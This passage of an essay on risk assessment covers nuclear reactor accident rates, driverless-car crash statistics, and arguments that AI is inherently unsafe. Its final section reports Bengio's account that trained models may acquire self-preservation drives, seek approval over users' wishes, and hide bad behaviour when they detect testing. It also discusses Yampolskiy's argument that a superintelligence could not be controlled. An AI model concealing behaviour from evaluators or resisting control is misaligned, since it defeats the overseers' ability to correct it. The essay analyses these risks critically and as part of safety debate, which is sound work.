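Three Mile Island shows both the weakness and the value of the method. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of a core melt in the three and a half years after the study was only about 1 percent. But the team had found that a small leak could matter more than the large pipe break that designers feared most, and that human error deserved much more attention. In the accident, a stuck valve caused a small leak, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A utility that ignored the study's probability and acted on its list of weak points would have been well prepared.

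Raju goes further and argues that the accident record rules out the low rates of core damage that manufacturers estimate for new designs, even if safety has improved exponentially over the years. Westinghouse estimates the yearly chance of core damage at about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000 reactor, and Areva estimated about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR. Raju's calculation is convincing for the reactors in the accident record, but none of them was an AP1000 or an EPR. Steady improvement across the whole fleet is also a poor model of a design that removes a major cause of accidents in one step.

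Raju also argues that the nuclear industry does not trust its own figures when it has to pay for accidents. Suppose a meltdown would cost $100 billion and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, so full insurance ought to be cheap. Yet reactor companies have pressed for limits on their liability. This is some evidence for his argument, but an insurer might refuse to sell the insurance even if it believed the probability, because a single claim could bankrupt it.

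### Which reactors belong in the sum

Dividing old accidents by reactor-years to estimate risk assumes that the plants are interchangeable. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, discussed a similar assumption about American presidents in his 2014 talk *Beware of the Assumptions*. Four presidents were assassinated in the 211 years from 1789 to 2000, a yearly risk of 1.9 percent, 48 times that of a firefighter. Apostolakis (2014) denies that a modern president faces this risk, because presidents no longer live and travel as Lincoln did.

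The order of events can matter as much as their number. Apostolakis imagines an astronaut whose spacecraft has failed on one of its five flights. If the first flight failed and engineers then fixed the fault, the astronaut has some reason for confidence. If the latest flight failed, the astronaut should want an explanation before boarding, even though the failure frequency is the same.

Choosing which past cases to count is the reference-class problem. The results for reactors depend on the choice, as these approximate figures show:

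| Reactors counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accident rate | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial reactors | 6 | 20,700 | 1 in 3,450 | Old gas-cooled reactors and new water-cooled ones carry the same risk |
| Water-cooled reactors | 4 | 18,700 | 1 in 4,700 | The coolant matters most, so Chernobyl belongs but Saint-Laurent does not |
| American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,839 (by 2014) | 1 in 3,800 | The country's rules and operators matter too |
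| AP1000 and EPR | 0 | 60 | None observed | Only recent designs are relevant |

The second row assumes that gas-cooled reactors account for about 2,000 of the total reactor-years. Narrowing the class can also make reactors look less safe. One analyst counted only boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima and found three damaged cores in 1,900 reactor-years, or about one per 630.

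The last row covers the most relevant reactors but provides almost no information about their risk. Their 60 reactor-years without an accident are only enough to make a yearly risk above about 5 percent unlikely, as with the sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation. To rule out a yearly rate above 1 in a million per reactor with 95 percent confidence, the new reactors would have to run for 3 million reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet of 390 about 7,700 years.

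Apostolakis concludes that regulators should learn from past accidents but rely on assessments of present plants rather than on how often accidents have happened. After Three Mile Island, for example, American regulators changed operator training and the rules for relief valves and backup water supplies. After Fukushima, they required plants to prepare for worse floods and earthquakes than their designers had assumed. At least some of these changes very likely helped.

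It is hard to know how much the reforms helped. Nearly sixteen years have passed since Fukushima without another such accident, but a gap that long would occur by chance about one time in six even if the old rate of one accident per 3,450 reactor-years still applied. The record is consistent with either a large improvement or none. An assessment can account for each reform, but only by assuming that the analysts understand how the next accident will start. Siu and colleagues, who defend the NRC's approach, accept that a large gap between the recorded and calculated accident rates is a good reason to re-examine the models.

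In 1981, Perrow forecast one serious accident or near accident every 25 plant-years. American reactors have since run for thousands of reactor-years without a meltdown. The forecast was far too high if it meant accidents like Three Mile Island, but it could still be right if "near accident" is defined loosely enough.

### Counting costs instead of melted cores

Counting smaller events as well provides more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured the severity of nuclear accidents by their cost in dollars. They found that events costing over $20 million had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. A summary of their work, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2023), covers 216 events, whereas a count of meltdowns includes six or eight.

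In the range of costs that Wheatley and colleagues fitted, more than a quarter of the accidents that exceed any given cost also exceed ten times that cost. A few disasters therefore account for most of the total cost, and a long run of cheap accidents offers little reassurance. For 388 operating reactors, they estimate a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, which is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percent a year worldwide.

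Apostolakis's earlier objection also applies to this paper. The estimate treats accidents at old plants as evidence about present ones, and it cannot yet measure what the reforms after Fukushima achieved. Dollar cost also depends on things other than the reactor, such as land prices and how large an area a government evacuates. Very few of the 216 events cost nearly as much as Fukushima, so the estimate for the worst accidents depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

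In comments to the University of Sussex, Spencer Wheatley said that the industry's responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a measurable effect, but that the fleet still consists mainly of second-generation technology and would probably need enormous changes to remove the possibility of another Fukushima. If so, old accidents are reasonable evidence about most reactors running today, but much weaker evidence about a reactor that works differently. A later study, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attributes 95 percent of the risk to external factors and calculates that designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years.

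### Switching off the cooling at Shidao Bay

In 2023 engineers at Shidao Bay, in China's Shandong province, deliberately created the kind of emergency that destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The plant, called HTR-PM, has two small reactors cooled by helium. Its fuel is in thousands of spheres that move slowly down through the core, and the helium leaves at 750°C, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation.

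Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe one test on each reactor. Each was producing 200 megawatts of heat, about four-fifths of full power, when the engineers switched off the active power supply. With no powered system left to carry away the fuel's remaining heat, the reactors cooled down naturally.

They could do so because the core produces very little heat for its size. Power Magazine puts its output at about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that in a common type of water-cooled reactor. The heat escapes by conduction, radiation and natural circulation to a cooling system outside the reactor vessel. In a compact water-cooled core, the fuel produces heat faster than those routes could remove it.

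Japanese engineers ran a harsher test on a smaller helium-cooled reactor. With the reactor at full power, they stopped all the gas circulators, which normally cool the core, and kept out the control rods, which normally shut it down. The JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that the core temperature rose for a time. But in this type of reactor the chain reaction weakens as the fuel gets hotter, so the power fell without the rods.

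These tests refute the claim that every fission reactor will melt if it loses powered cooling, but other hazards remain. The spheres still contain radioactive waste that produces heat, so the whole plant does not qualify as "inherently safe" under the 1991 definitions. Air entering through a broken pipe could corrode the hot graphite in the core, and a leak in the steam generator could let water into the helium circuit. Zhang and colleagues did not test these accidents.

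As with lawn darts, much depends on how broadly someone defines the category. Among fission reactors, HTR-PM is a new design that removes one of the best-known causes of disaster. If the category is water-cooled reactors, HTR-PM is not in it, and the record of Three Mile Island and Fukushima has little bearing on its safety. A drawback of its low power density is that the plant needs a large vessel to produce a modest amount of electricity. The tests show that the design can survive a loss of cooling, but not that it is cheap enough to replace other reactors.

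### Rules for any reactor

Regulators wrote most of their rules for large water-cooled reactors. A requirement for emergency pumps that flood the core makes sense at Three Mile Island but not for the helium-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay. The IAEA's *Proposal for a Technology-Neutral Safety Approach for New Reactor Designs* (2007) would begin with rules that apply to any reactor and derive the detailed requirements for each type from them.

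The proposal expresses numerical safety goals as a curve that limits how often an accident of each severity may happen, but it leaves the actual numbers for others to decide. To take invented figures, a plant might be allowed a minor release once in 100 years, but a release that forced a town to evacuate only once in a million years. Every reactor would also have to control the chain reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material. A water-cooled plant could remove heat with pumps, for example, and a helium-cooled one by conduction.

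Designers would then need several layers of protection, as independent of one another as possible. They would look for ways each function could fail, add protection, and check the result against the curve. If it fell short, they would change the design and repeat the process. For NuScale's reactor, this process should reveal the falling module as readily as a broken pipe.

The approach appeals to anyone who wants to judge a technology by its best design, because it sets one limit and lets each design try to meet it. But a new reactor has no accident record, so the decision would rest mainly on probabilistic assessment, where the risk of missing something is greatest. The IAEA's experts therefore also call for research, test facilities and possibly pilot plants. Tests like those at Shidao Bay can show whether a safeguard works under known conditions, but not how often natural events or staff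 actions will create untested ones.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

To compare how deadly nuclear power and its alternatives are, analysts divide the deaths from each source by the electricity it produces, usually in terawatt-hours. None of the figures so far makes this comparison. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year.

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all of them from air pollution. Nuclear plants have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours worldwide. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to that accident, and Japanese authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation. Together these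 come to about 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about 1/400 of coal's rate. Some estimates for Chernobyl are as high as 60,000 deaths, which would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6, still about 1/40 of coal's.

Accident frequency gives the opposite impression. There have been six core-damage accidents in 100,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear generation, or about one per 17,000 terawatt-hours. At the European death rate for coal, coal plants generating 17,000 terawatt-hours would kill about 400,000 people in normal operation. Perrow left these deaths out when he called for abandoning nuclear power.

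The coal figure varies widely with the plant's filters and the number of people who live downwind, and it excludes the effects of climate change. Wind and solar power also cause very few deaths per terawatt-hour, so a comparison with coal doesn't show whether a country should choose a reactor over them. Death rates also leave out the towns around Chernobyl and Fukushima that people had to leave, some of them permanently.

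## Machines compared with people: the case of driverless cars

Reactors and coal plants are hard to compare because they harm people in such different ways. Driverless taxis are easier to compare with human drivers, because both do the same job on the same streets and the harm comes from crashes. Waymo has the longest record. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

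### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has driven n miles without killing anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a small p is very close to e^(−pn). To find how dangerous the car could still be, look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

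If a car drives n miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A car that has driven a million miles without a death could still have a rate of three deaths per million miles, about 300 times the American rate of roughly one per 100 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

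Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not prove a car safe before its maker sold it to the public. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road.

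The figure of 275 million miles depends on the human death rate, which has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, 224 million miles without a death would be enough. Injuries are so much more common that four million miles without one would be enough, which is why the useful comparisons so far are about injuries.

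### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless taxi company's record covers only its own cars, so comparing it with the human rate of crashes per mile would make the company look worse than it is. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

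People also fail to report many crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. The researchers therefore divide the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68, so 100 reported crashes become an estimated 147. They make no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone.

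Finally, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. The last two adjustments are reasonable, but both tend to raise the human rate and so favour Waymo.

### Fewer injuries

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used this method on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo lists 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in serious injuries as 85 percent. In Waymo's data, that figure rose to 92 percent after 170 million miles and 94 percent by March 2026.

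These are the results to June 2026. The last column is an approximate 95 percent range, worked out from the number of Waymo crashes and treating the human rate as exact:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
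| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. It had 2 injury crashes with no other vehicle involved, such as running into a pole, compared with 72 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, of which Waymo had 88 compared with 169 for human drivers, so this type now makes up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind, which a car has limited ability to prevent.

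### A check by insurers' researchers

Waymo employs the researchers who produced these figures. They published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data, but a company studying its own product makes many small choices that could together bias the results in its favor.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tried a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human crash count unchanged and reduced the driverless count. Companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, so the researchers used each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. Of 736 crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024, only 22 percent were judged to meet this standard, even with the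 doubtful cases included.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68 percent (range 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

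The mileage still comes from Waymo, but only an extraordinary error would bring its crash rate up to the human level. The true distance would have to be about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

The two methods' results differ most for San Francisco, where Waymo calculates 90 percent fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76 percent fewer. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is lower, at 1.27, because it covers the whole urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Central San Francisco is surely more dangerous than its suburbs, but a fivefold difference shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. Even so, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half the lower human benchmark.

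Counting minor crashes, Waymo's cars crashed only 35 percent less often than human drivers in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 3 percent more often, but that figure means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there in the period.

### Whether Waymo can claim fewer deaths

At four million miles a week, Waymo probably reached 275 million miles in July 2026, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. A driver in the Waymo could have done little about it, but the benchmark includes this crash because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

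Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It lists three crashes under "serious injury or death", so at most three were fatal, unless another was left out because its police report is missing. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

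If Waymo had the same risk as those drivers, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be about 2 percent, of at most two, 6 percent, and of at most three, 15 percent. A claim that Waymo has a lower risk of fatal crashes would therefore meet the usual 95 percent standard if it has had one, but not if it has had two or three. The deaths alone do not yet prove that its cars kill fewer people, but the large fall in serious injuries makes it likely, since a crash that kills often differs from one that causes serious injury only by a little speed or luck.

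### Cruise and Tesla

If these results were true of driverless cars in general, other companies' cars should have similar records. Nobody can check this properly, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, without using mileage. As with Waymo, relatively few of the crashes happened at intersections or involved a single vehicle. But if a company's crashes of every type doubled, the mix would stay the same, so it can't show whether the company's cars are safe.

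Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis mainly in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of its reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. In 2023 Cruise had 38 such crashes in driverless operation, and Waymo had 16. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study of San Francisco, used mileage the companies gave to California's regulator and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though neither had driven much more than a million miles. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

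Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares this with three human baselines:

| Human baseline | Miles per crash | How much more often Tesla's robotaxis crashed |
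|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | Almost 9 times |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's own estimate | 229,000 | 4 times |
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

The worst of these figures, a factor of nearly nine, is unfair to Tesla because the benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. With the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the factor falls to about five. Tesla's 14 reports may also include bumps too minor for people to report to the police. If only 22 percent were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, about three would remain, or 3.9 per million miles, which is close to the human rate of 4.06 and three times Waymo's. The real share is probably higher than 22 percent, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025. Outsiders cannot determine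 the share by reading the reports, as Teoh and colleagues did, because Tesla blacks out its descriptions of what happened. Every car also had a human safety monitor until January 2026.

In July 2026 Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covers every crash the police would hear about, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about eight crashes per million miles, twice the human rate. An average human driver would have about a one in five chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash.

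The evidence since then is mixed. Loynds (2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's purpose-built taxi in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four of them happened in driverless service, all at walking or jogging pace, and that both crashes with injuries happened in tests with a driver aboard. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage.

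So the good record covers only Waymo's cars on the streets where Waymo has chosen to run them. It still refutes the claim that driverless cars must be more dangerous than human drivers, since one working design is enough to disprove that. But it gives a passenger in another company's car very little reason for confidence.

### Slower streets and empty seats

Waymo's cars may have easier journeys than human drivers do. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less. For human drivers the share was 8 percent, although about a quarter of their crash records gave no limit. If Waymo keeps mostly to slow streets, its crashes will be milder whoever is driving. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so neither study could correct for this. Other differences put Waymo at a disadvantage. For example, 41 percent of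 its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, and driving late at night is more dangerous. Neither record includes much driving in snow.

The correction for unreported crashes matters less than one might expect. Without it, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent.

A taxi with no driver also has one fewer person to injure, and it often has nobody in it at all. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Nineteen percent of the crashes with an empty car involved more than simple property damage, compared with 45 percent of those with an occupied car. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen just as much as injuries, so empty seats cannot explain most of the drop in injuries.

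Empty cars may add to traffic, which could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 percent before injuries increased, but this arithmetic is wrong, and mostly understates Waymo's case. At 18 percent of the human injury rate, a taxi can drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before the total number of injury crashes rises. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the taxi replaces almost no driving, and every mile adds a little risk.

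### Better than which driver?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) therefore calls the human driver a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

Suppose that sober, attentive drivers have half the average crash rate. Compared with them, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 64 percent instead of 82, and its reduction in police-reportable crashes, by the IIHS method, would be 37 percent instead of 68. The real figure for sober drivers is unknown, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars changes the result slightly. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had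 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A city deciding whether to license the taxis should compare them with the average driver, because they will replace some drunk drivers as well as careful ones. A sober parent deciding whether to drive the children to school or send them by taxi should compare the taxi with drivers like themselves. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber should compare Waymo with professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no adequate public data on them.

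In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state road safety officials, makes the opposite complaint, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that demanding perfection would keep the more dangerous driver on the road. But a regulator can allow driverless taxis because they are safer than human drivers and still insist that they improve, as HSE does with risks that are tolerable but not negligible.

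### When the software changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same for all n miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it has changed. Waymo, however, keeps releasing new software and entering new cities, while airliner manufacturers change their designs slowly.

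The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to show that a new software release is safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars usually have about three, so a release that drove no better than people would be obvious within a week or two. Serious injuries are rarer, so it would take about 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks, to show that a release was better than the human average. For fatal crashes, it would take about 136 million miles without one, or eight months. If Waymo replaces its software more often than that, no release will drive far enough to show that it has fewer fatal crashes than the human average.

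Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data on different versions of a technology, as they did with automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. It also evaluates each release before using it and sets out the evidence in a safety case. Pooling is a fair way to measure the programme's overall effect on road safety. But next month's software has to be judged by the tests before its release, which outsiders cannot check nearly as easily as a crash count.

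### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had driven past such a bus about twenty times. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars by updating it remotely. The district said some violations had happened after Waymo had already tried to fix the problem.

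Human drivers illegally pass school buses millions of times a year in the United States, so Waymo's cars may not have been worse than average. But human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of each other, whereas Waymo's cars share their software, so a car in Atlanta will probably make the same mistake as a car in Austin in the same situation.

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain dangerous error on a given day. About three of them will make it each day, and more than ten almost never will. Now suppose 3,000 driverless cars share a fault that has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing on a given day, but affects every car when it does. The average is still three errors a day, but all 3,000 cars fail together about once every three years. If the fault didn't appear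 in the first year, the fleet's crash record for that year would look perfect.

The school-bus fault was far milder than that. It appeared only in a particular situation and injured no one, so it was absent from the injury statistics. The people running the buses noticed it. A fleet can therefore have excellent injury rates while carrying a fault that will eventually hurt a child.

Tesla may have a similar problem. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 cars would be affected, and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner sent three links to videos, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

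One advantage of shared software is that a company that finds the right correction can send it to every car overnight, which would be impossible with three thousand human drivers. The benefit depends on finding the fault before it does much damage and on getting the correction right, which took more than one attempt in Austin.

### Where a human baseline stops working

Injury crashes are a good basis for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Human drivers have enough of them to give a reliable baseline, the crashes are counted in roughly the same way for both, and the worst ordinary crash kills a few people. A company can therefore learn from its failures, as the airlines did, without any one failure being a catastrophe. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays is similar, because hospitals can measure how often radiologists miss tumours, and each mistake harms one patient.

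The comparison is much less useful for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new cause of crashes. For example, someone could break into a taxi company's computers and send every car an update that makes it accelerate at the next crossing. No human driver could cause a disaster like that, so the human rate is zero and a driverless fleet could not improve on it.

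Millions of miles without incident are also weak evidence that an attack of this kind is unlikely. It would strike the whole fleet at once, so the relevant measure is the fleet's years in service, regardless of its size. Waymo has carried the public for about six years. If nobody has carried out such an attack in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one every two years. To get a tighter limit, an analyst would have to study the design: who can send an update, whether all the cars install it at once, and whether a car can still stop safely if an attacker controls its software.

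## Whether a fault can survive every redesign: the case of AI models

One company's driverless cars can all share a fault because they run the same software. People who call AI inherently unsafe make the much broader claim that every system of a certain kind has the same fault, no matter who builds it or how often it is redesigned. In terms of the formula, they are saying that even the best feasible design would carry a risk above the tolerance level. But they disagree about which kind of AI this applies to.

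People who call AI inherently unsafe mean different kinds of systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, means any AI far more capable than people. Yoshua Bengio means agents that pursue goals. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, means language models, though he thinks AI of another design can be safe. A smaller group argues that any machinery able to maintain itself without people would eventually kill humans.

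| Critic | What they call unsafe | What they think could be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | AI far beyond human ability | Weaker AI with narrow uses |
| Bengio | Goal-pursuing agents trained by today's methods | A predictor with no goals, and perhaps agents built from it |
| LeCun | Language models | Systems that plan towards set objectives within guardrails |
| "Substrate needs" argument | Machinery that sustains itself | AI that still depends on people |

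A superhuman agent that was built on a language model and ran its own factories would belong to all four kinds. But the critics support one another less than they seem to when listed together. Yampolskiy, for example, would reject LeCun's guardrails for any system far cleverer than the people who wrote the guardrails.

### Yampolskiy and the limits of prediction

In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Yampolskiy argues that people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, because anyone who could predict its every decision would have to be as intelligent as it is. He says people also could not follow a full explanation of its reasoning or check all the software it might write, and concludes that they could not control it. He compares the search for a safe superintelligence to the search for a perpetual motion machine, because the system might run indefinitely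 and one failure could be final.

He also puts the burden of proof on the optimists. In a 2021 passage quoted in the online essay *The Control Problem*, he complains that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control such an AI. That is a fair objection to anyone who is sure they could, but the lack of a proof does not make control impossible. The essay points out that flying machines once seemed impossible.

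The weakest premise is that control requires detailed prediction. Someone playing a strong chess program cannot predict its next move, but can predict that the move will be legal, that the program will win, and that it will stop if somebody cuts the power. Safety depends on broad predictions like these. Yampolskiy can answer that a superintelligence would not be confined to a chessboard and might stop people from cutting the power. That worry is serious, but it concerns the system's goals and access, and engineers may be able to influence both.

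Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but engineers can choose to write a program they can verify. The builders of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote it together with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. Developers train today's AI models instead of writing them line by line, however, and nobody knows how to produce a comparable proof for these models.

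Running a system forever does not make a disaster certain either. If the chance of losing control stays at one in 1,000 a year, a loss of control will probably happen within 700 years. But if the yearly chance falls from that level by 7 percent a year, as the risk of flying has, the chance that it ever happens is about 1.4 percent. Yampolskiy therefore needs a reason why the yearly risk could not keep falling.

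### Bengio's predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues attribute the risk to agency, the capacity to pursue goals, rather than to intelligence itself. Bengio explained the reasoning in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, from which it can pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to win approval, and that is not always the same as doing what people want. The model ends up with goals that nobody chose. Developers try to correct the bad behaviour they find, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may hide the rest.

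Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas a language model predicts what a person would write next. Scientist AI would use much the same training data, but with labels that separate facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from things people have said. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the system would have to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation is that they are mistaken. It would also indicate how far to trust each probability it gives. Like a weather model, it would make predictions without aiming for any particular outcome.

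A predictor of this sort could check the actions of an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and the predictor estimates a 3 percent chance that another team still needs it. If the owner has set a limit of 0.1 percent, the system blocks the deletion.

The weakest step in the argument against agents is the claim that every capable agent must acquire hidden goals, and Bengio himself no longer seems to believe it. He told Wiblin that he can turn the predictor into an agent with the same guarantees by asking it which action would probably achieve the user's goal while remaining safe. If he is right, the fault is in how developers now train agents, which is an engineering problem.

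Bengio's remedy is unproven in practice. Its guarantees hold only if the training meets certain mathematical conditions, and in April he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero, his research organisation, also plans to adapt existing models, which would be cheaper but lose the guarantees. It had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. The guarantees would not cover people who deliberately use the system to do harm, which Bengio now considers more likely to lead to catastrophe than an accidental loss of control.

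Bengio sets an upper bound on tolerable risk by refusing to accept even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies, spread over fifty years, gives each person a yearly risk of one in 5,000. That is twice the limit HSE suggests for the public, so rejecting a risk that high is not unusually strict.

### LeCun on language models

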